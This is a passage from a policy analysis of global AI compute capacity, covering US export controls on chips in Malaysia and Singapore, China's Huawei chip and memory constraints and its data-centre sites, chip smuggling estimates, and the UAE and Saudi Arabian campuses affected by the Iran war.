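The exemption for American companies affects who can own a cluster in the five countries more than whether those countries can host one. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim of Malaysia has said that Google has a $15 billion project there. If Google spent all of that on AI capacity at New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, it could build a little under half a gigawatt without a destination licence. A Malaysian company would need a licence for each order of the same chips that it was not already cleared to receive. So would a Japanese or French company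 building in Malaysia, even though it could buy the chips freely at home.

The limit on Chinese customers also applies to American-owned data centres. In Malaysia, Google would need a licence to offer a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, just as a local operator would. Malaysian customers can rent from either Google or a local operator.

A local company, such as a Malaysian firm, could probably still take part and avoid the licence requirement by providing the building and power to an American cloud company, because the exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips. The American company would still decide who uses them.

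Licensing also makes ownership riskier over time. A data centre that replaces its chips every four years may be refused a licence for the replacements, even if it received one for the first set. The United States has made five major changes to its policy since October 2022, more than one a year, so a project that takes two or three years to build is likely to face different rules when it opens. American companies also face this risk, but their position in these five countries is currently safer.

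The controls are much less of an obstacle in most of Europe, Japan and India. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule particularly helped India and Poland, which had been in tier 2, because companies there can now order chips without a national limit. Power, money and supply are more likely to limit what these countries can build.

### The government's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that remote access could let embargoed countries train and run models for military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It says the five countries need licences because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips shipped there may end up elsewhere. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John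 Moolenaar, welcomed the change.

There is a good case for treating chip purchases and rentals alike, because if a developer can train the same model on rented chips, a ban on buying them mostly changes who owns the hardware. The government's case for its list of countries is weaker. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule contains no country-by-country evidence. There is public evidence for Malaysia, whose recorded server exports to China don't match China's recorded imports, but this has no bearing on Brazil.

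Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how it adds up linked sites. An operator with data centres in several countries may have to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. BIS has dropped the usual allowance for small amounts of American content, so a foreign-made server that contains a controlled chip is still subject to the rule.

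The legality of past rentals is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre projects contestable. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave operators good reason to think that renting was lawful. BIS will probably find it easier to stop new contracts than to punish old ones.

Singapore objects mainly to the suggestion that it tolerates evasion. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement calling the country a "trusted international business hub". *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies use chips there.

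Malaysia has more to lose as a host. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. On 1 December, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let those conditions restrict investors from China or elsewhere. He was describing limits on where companies may export chips they produce in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The November rule mainly concerns chips that enter the country and who uses them, so his statement does not make clear how far his government will help to enforce it.

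### Whether the United States can enforce the rule

Enforcement depends on knowing who owns and uses each chip, but Malaysia does not currently know who imports them. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The new licence applications and the reports on exempt sales should give BIS much of this information for future shipments, but not for chips that arrived earlier. BIS would still have to share the information with Malaysia.

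Remote use is harder to observe than a shipment, which customs officers can inspect. A customer who rents chips through a shell company in a third country may look like any other client. The operator may not see what the customer's software does, so it can be hard to tell whether the customer has switched from running an exempt recommender system to training a language model. An operator that deliberately ignores warning signs can still break the law, because "knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, but proving that awareness may take investigators years.

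Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with chips in Malaysia, will be an early test. In November, BIS put it and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia has since told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with the seven companies. Lawmakers in Washington are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

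Washington can also pressure host governments. BIS has threatened import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. For Malaysia and Singapore, which depend heavily on trade in electronics, these threats may matter more than the risk that BIS catches any particular company.

The list of five countries may change. Singapore and the United States agreed in mid-November to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). An agreement could lead to easier terms. In Malaysia, Anwar called the restrictions "quite worrying" on 6 December but said the situation was under control for now. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that two of his ministers will assess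 the effects.

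## China: ample electricity and too few chips

China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States but has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Its factories can't make enough advanced chips, and the US and Chinese governments restrict purchases of American ones. China will probably host sites of a gigawatt or more by 2030, but they will do much less computing than American sites with the same power.

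Electricity is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States, partly because China has invested in power plants and transmission lines, according to Fortune (2026). Since 2021, a national programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute has steered data centres towards regions with cheap, plentiful power. Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects under the programme, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as is usual for AI chips, the whole region has the equivalent of about 367,000 H100s, a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2.

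### What Huawei can produce

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China makes itself. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, with the combined speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimated that Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips, with the combined speed of 23 million H100s. On these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei.

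Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the four-year-old H100. It counts as about 0.5 H100e, less than the 0.76 of its predecessor, the 910C, partly because Huawei made the processor smaller. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, but Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's less advanced process produces more defects, and a smaller processor is less likely to contain one.

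Specified speed probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the teams couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Another developer, Z.ai, has since reportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Ascend chips, so the software problems no longer rule out training a strong model, though they still take up engineers' time. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the chip shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", with the work of adapting models to Chinese chips as part of the burden.

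Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips at full speed, while Huawei plans to ship one this year that links 8,192. In a system that large, data traveling between distant chips has to pass through several shared links, which can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows the chips.

### Why memory is the limit now

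Huawei is short of HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls cut off sales at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The table shows where the memory for the 1.5 million chips comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
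| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half use slower memory, which suits the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request. Generating the answer, the next stage, requires much more data from memory for each calculation. Epoch AI calls its estimates of smuggled memory highly speculative, but they affect a fairly small part of the total.

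With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 120,000 H100e in 2026, or one two-hundredth of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI breaks this gap into two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. Nvidia's chips also do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of HBM, so the gap in total computing power is about 200-fold. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold as CXMT expands and more of its output is usable. But the gap in computing per gigabyte should grow to ninefold because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The total gap would still be about 100-fold, and Huawei would produce the equivalent of around 1 million H100s a year.

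Slow chips therefore become a bigger part of the problem as the memory shortage eases. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei compares slightly better on inference. With Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured by how fast the chips can read their memory.

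Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year, no more than about a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

### What stacked logic might change

American controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until at least 2030. Huawei nevertheless plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain by late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20%, so most of the speedup has to come from larger processors or more processors per package.

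The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Nvidia will be well ahead by then. Its B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and the gap between the two companies' best chips should reach about 17.5-fold next year.

Huawei's long-term answer is "LogicFolding", which stacks two or more layers of processor circuits. This fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. It also shortens some of the wires, which saves time and power. Huawei is trying the technique on phone chips first, and reports that this year's model has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. The first AI chip to use it, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030.

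Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and run cool. The chance that a piece of silicon has no defects falls exponentially with its area. If 70% of phone processors of 137 square millimetres work, the share for an AI processor of 800 square millimetres is:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

A stacked chip works only if every layer works. If manufacturers didn't test the layers before bonding them, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but little more than 1% of the AI chips would. Huawei's current AI processors are only about 400 square millimetres, so one in eight is a more realistic figure for them. Testing each layer first would avoid much of this loss, but removing heat from a stack that uses hundreds of watts would still be difficult.

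Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 by stacking circuits. Stacking could let it keep improving its chips without better lithography machines. But even if it succeeds, Huawei is unlikely to take the lead, because Nvidia should start stacking circuits in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's three largest AI sites. Huawei doesn't publish the campus's capacity, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated it from satellite images.

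Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. One of the three zones had too little cooling for modern AI chips, so they left it out. The other two zones had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

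Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were in use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears in the images where fans were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, which is the reported rate for the area. That brings the power in use to 170 MW.

Cottier and Bye estimated which chips Horinger contained by comparing the opening dates with Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger would then have about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship site.

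Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 lowers the share to about 5.5%, but the fourth building should bring it back to 7% when it opens around the end of the year. The next table compares Horinger with two other Chinese sites. VNET's figures, from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, are for the end of 2026.

| Site | Power of computing equipment | H100e | H100e per gigawatt |
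|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190,000 |

Zhangbei uses almost exactly as much power as Horinger but has less than half the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, it probably runs on H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with the export controls of the time.

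Horinger wasn't especially quick to build. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the campus took 34 months to reach 170 MW, while Amazon had nearly 500 MW running at New Carlisle within 18 months. A lack of chips may explain part of the delay. One building was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025 but didn't start operating until May 2026. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when three American sites should have record capacities of around 2 GW each.

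### Reported gigawatt sites

Several Chinese companies have announced or reportedly planned much larger sites. Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips and is partly running, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The report relies on one anonymous source, who didn't give the location. In August, the energy company Envision opened a campus with a planned capacity of 2 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of about 1 GW there, which could start operating in late 2027 or early 2028.

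None of these reports shows that China has a gigawatt of AI chips running in one place. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. At Horinger's 1.5 kW of computing power per chip, a site with 1 GW of total power would need around 500,000 chips, a third of Huawei's output this year. Tom's Hardware points out that China can construct the buildings for a 1 GW site much faster than it can make the chips to fill them.

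DeepSeek's order shows how large the shortfall can be. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger has now. If the chips use as much power as Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's next building, they would draw about 280 MW. At that rate, DeepSeek would need to order many more to use the whole gigawatt.

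Beijing is also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centres over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers. That is about $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies will invest in 2026, though Chinese companies will also spend their own money. The 80% requirement would guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers but would not ease the memory shortage.

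### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can supplement Huawei's output with foreign chips, most importantly Nvidia's H200, which has the same specified speed as the H100 but more memory. The United States has reviewed H200 sales to China case by case since January 2026 and has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

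Few of the chips have reached mainland China, because Beijing also requires permission to import them. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), and the first small batches arrived in August. Each approved company may buy up to about 100,000 chips but must keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong is the obvious place to put them, but *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it can't supply enough power to run them.

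By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

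Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October. If that covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia hasn't yet counted most of the chips as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than the two anonymous sources believe. If the stockpile is as large as reported, releasing it would add almost a third to the 1.9 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025.

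Chinese companies are also buying slower chips that don't need special approval. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the card stays below the 4,800 TPP threshold for data-centre chips, each one provides at most 0.3 H100e. The whole order could then total up to 900,000 H100e, about as much as Huawei's output this year. Graphics cards usually have slower links than data-centre chips, so these would be more useful for inference than for training a leading model.

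Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its median of 660,000 H100e through 2025. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of 530,000. The second used reports on the number of sellers inside China and how much each sold, and gave 700,000.

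The 90% range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. At the top of the range, more than half of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had a lower median, 452,000 H100e, but a similar range. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank.

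According to Epoch AI, chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, but it may not keep growing, because the authorities have since broken up several large operations. Prices suggest that demand is still strong. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

There is no good public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access should push some of this demand back to China.

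### Whether the controls hold China back

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in chip output. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimates support this, since Huawei would need more than three years at its 2026 rate to make that much compute. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is plausible only for chips with Chinese-made HBM, because a hundredfold increase in Huawei's total output would be 88 million H100e, nearly four times what Nvidia will make this year.

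Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the share at 50% in May 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American restrictions. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* calls the Z.ai site one of the clearest signs that building around the controls is working. Having more customers also helps Huawei improve its software, because developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults and help fix them.

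The critics are probably right about demand, but Huawei currently can't get enough memory for the chips it could already sell, so extra customers do little to raise its output in the short run. Their money does help pay for new factories and better software, which may matter more by 2030.

The argument that export controls speed up China's chip industry is much stronger for controls on finished chips than for controls on memory and lithography machines. Restrictions on finished chips push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, while restrictions on memory and lithography machines make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Lifting the American restrictions on finished chips might not reverse the effect, because Beijing is now limiting imports itself. It reportedly wants companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference.

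In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025), Blablová and Rahman found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. They still expected China to remain at least one generation behind because of problems with manufacturing and software. Their caution looks justified, since the gap is now growing again, although some of the apparent growth comes from comparing chips in 4-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, which favours Nvidia's recent designs.

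### Prospects for 2030 and beyond

China is very likely to host a large cluster by 2030, partly because the threshold is 1 GW of power, which inefficient chips reach with less computing capacity. Huawei already makes enough chips in a year to fill about three such sites if they all went to the same few customers, but many Chinese developers share them and use a large part for inference.

A frontier cluster is much less likely. With the chips that Epoch AI expects in 2030, a 4 GW American cluster might hold 16 million H100e, about as much computing power as Huawei would produce in all of 2030 in the optimistic memory scenario. China could build a frontier cluster only by concentrating its chips at a single developer or by importing far more than either government now allows.

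Some observers think China could overtake the United States after 2030. By then, China might have its own advanced lithography machines, which would let SMIC make denser chips, and its new memory factories would be running. American developers could also run short of electricity while China still had plenty. The US lead in chipmaking would matter less if the country couldn't power more chips.

China could overtake the United States in AI computing power, but probably not in the first few years of the 2030s. If Huawei made the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips in 2030 and doubled its output every year, it would need until about 2033 to match what Nvidia should produce in 2028. China generates more electricity, but Colossus 2 in the United States does about two and a half times as much computing per gigawatt as Horinger in China, which roughly cancels out that lead. The amount of new power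 each country can connect every year matters more than total generation. China could overtake sooner if American construction stalled for several years, or if Chinese chips became much more efficient.

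## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as hosts

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plenty of energy, as China does, but the United States lets them buy the chips that China lacks. Both have announced several gigawatts of AI data centres but have built little of that capacity. In early December 2026, the UAE had finished the buildings for 200 MW at its main campus and was starting to test them. Saudi Arabia was still constructing the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus. The UAE will probably host a large cluster by the end of 2030, unless war with Iran stops construction, but Saudi Arabia probably won't.

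### What oil and gas states offer and what they lack

In the Carnegie model, cheap fuel matters less than a fast grid connection. The Gulf states' greater advantage is that their governments control the utilities, the fuel and much of the land, so they can connect the data centres they want first.

In November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW of AI equipment, although few customers had signed up. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) points out that developers elsewhere usually arrange the chips first and then wait for the grid.

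Both states also have large investment funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has about $900 billion, so it could pay the deposits that chip and memory makers ask for. Location is another advantage, since nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, and someone using a chatbot in Mumbai or Cairo wouldn't notice the delay.

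Neither country makes AI chips or has a leading model developer. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has an Arabic language model called ALLaM, but it needs far less than the several gigawatts planned. The domestic markets are small, with roughly 11 million people in the UAE and 35 million in Saudi Arabia. Most of the planned capacity therefore needs foreign customers.

DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, wants to export compute from Neom, the new region Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). Humain, another Saudi company, plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country.

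### The Abu Dhabi campus

On 15 May 2025, the presidents of the UAE and the United States announced a plan for a 5 GW AI campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company backed by the state fund Mubadala, would build it and operate it with American partners, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The two governments reserved the compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. They also agreed to tighten "know-your-customer" checks, in which an operator verifies its customers' identities before renting them chips.

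Work began on the first gigawatt at the same time. Stargate UAE, the 1 GW project that G42 is building for OpenAI, has received most of the attention. Its first phase is 200 MW. In June 2026, the UAE expected this phase to be operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*.

On 8 December, Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete but not yet serving customers. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment. G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, is also preparing for the next phase. It is about to hand over a separate 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres*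 (2026).

The buildings took nearly 19 months, which is slower than Amazon's New Carlisle but fast by the standards of most countries. If commissioning takes about three months, the project will match the Carnegie model's estimate of 22 months for the UAE, which was based largely on this same project.

At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, the campus's 200 MW first phase would hold about 240,000 H100e, a sixth of Colossus 2's total. It would have nearly three times the compute of Huawei's Horinger site with only slightly more power. The Commerce Department calls the campus the largest outside the United States, but that is based on its planned 5 GW. The first phase is less than half the size of DayOne's 473 MW campus in Malaysia.

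### Who may own and use the chips in the UAE

The United States approved the chip sales in stages. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed sales of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to each of G42 and Humain. The department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). If each GB300 counts as one chip and needs 2 to 2.5 kW, 35,000 of them would use 70 to 90 MW, less than half the capacity of the first phase at Abu Dhabi.

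A much broader permission followed on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries but still requires a licence for AI chips unless the buyer and all end users are on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence for leading AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
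| Listed American companies and their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but American officials intend to review its applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Yes |

The American companies include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The UAE is the only country in the favoured group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes, through which governments coordinate restrictions on sensitive goods.

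An approval deadline for G42 and Core42 could change who owns the UAE's compute. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless American officials extend it (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*). To keep it without a new application, the two firms must "become U.S. companies" by then, a phrase the rule doesn't define (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*). Bloomberg reported that G42 has held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake (cited in Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*).

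If G42 sells, the UAE would still host the campus, but American companies would own or control most of the chips in it. The Emirati government could keep some, because its agencies have licence-free access with no expiry date. It is less clear how G42, OpenAI and the other partners will divide ownership of the chips at Stargate UAE.

The original agreement and the general export rules govern how the chips can be used. A company on the approved list still needs a licence for certain end uses and end users. The November 2026 limit on serving Chinese companies is an end-use control, so it should apply in Abu Dhabi as it does in Malaysia. The limit matters for G42 because its earlier licences were contentious, partly over fears that it would serve Chinese customers.

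The United States also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to stop companies from diverting goods. Some Emirati companies have adopted special rules on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion to meet the terms of earlier licences. Morgan Lewis expects American officials to ask other companies in the region to do the same, and thinks the UAE rule is likely to become a template for other Gulf states.

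### Saudi Arabia's Humain

The Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025. The company aims to have 1.9 GW of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock. Nexithon Technologies gives the 2030 target as 3 GW. The lower figure comes with a longer roadmap and seems more reliable.

Humain's projects are at very different stages:

- At Oxagon, in Neom, Humain and DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The cloud company Nebius may take up to 50 MW, with capacity arriving from the fourth quarter of 2027.
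- In Riyadh, Humain is seeking a contractor for a 100 MW site that it could expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract at about $1 billion.
- For a 6 GW campus, Humain has chosen a contractor to help plan the infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Planning at this stage is a long way from a commitment to build.

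Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centres in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. That official total covers the whole industry, and Humain's share of it is unclear. None of the three projects above is running yet.

Humain's plans for chips are more modest than its plans for buildings. In October 2026, it announced up to 84 MW of new capacity with Nvidia, or about 27,000 chips. The first deliveries were due before the end of the year (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). An unnamed American customer would take 50 MW of this capacity (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

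The approval of November 2025 may not cover all 27,000 chips. Its limit is 35,000 GB300-equivalents, and part of the order is for Nvidia's newer and faster Vera Rubin systems, so the total depends on the mix of chips. Humain can't avoid this question as G42 now can, because Saudi Arabia isn't in the favoured group. American companies there usually need licences too, so an American tenant alone wouldn't solve the problem.

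Humain's financing is also well short of its target. Two sources of money are fairly firm. The oil company Aramco bought 49% of Humain on 1 November and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year. A week later, the National Infrastructure Fund signed loans of up to $667 million, including the $373 million for the grid. The remaining $293 million is for chips that draw about 25 MW. At the first Colossus's hardware cost per megawatt, 25 MW would cost nearly $600 million, so the $293 million would pay for about half.

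The company also wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres and to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. The fund, Aramco's cash and the loans would total about $5.8 billion. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, 1.9 GW would cost about $61 billion. Even if the tenants supplied all their own chips, Humain would still need $12–18 billion for the buildings, power and cooling.

Saudi Arabia could cover the difference from its $900 billion fund, but the fund has told its companies to rely less on it, according to Kurt Davis Jr, a debt adviser quoted by Hancock. Davis also says that a listing in 2029 would come midway through construction, with most of the spending still ahead. Humain will therefore probably build as fast as it finds tenants, and more slowly than its targets imply.

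### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. In March, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Six months later, some of Amazon's services from those sites were still disrupted, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, a commercial campus, as a target in a video that included a map of the site. The campus is beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States stations aircraft.

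Reuters reported in September that the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller sites across the country. According to Stan's summary, planners were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, with the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether the UAE had approved the plan, what it would cost or how long it would take. The first two buildings were finished in December, which suggests that any redesign will mainly affect later phases.

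The UAE could still host a large cluster if the campus were split, since linked sites can train one model together. Smaller sites may be easier to connect to the grid. But each one needs its own substation, cooling, guards and air defence, and underground construction is slow. The UAE could therefore lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might affect the value of a 100 MW site in the UAE. Without the war's effects, the site is worth 3.5% more than an American one in their model.

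| Assumption or result | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance each year, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
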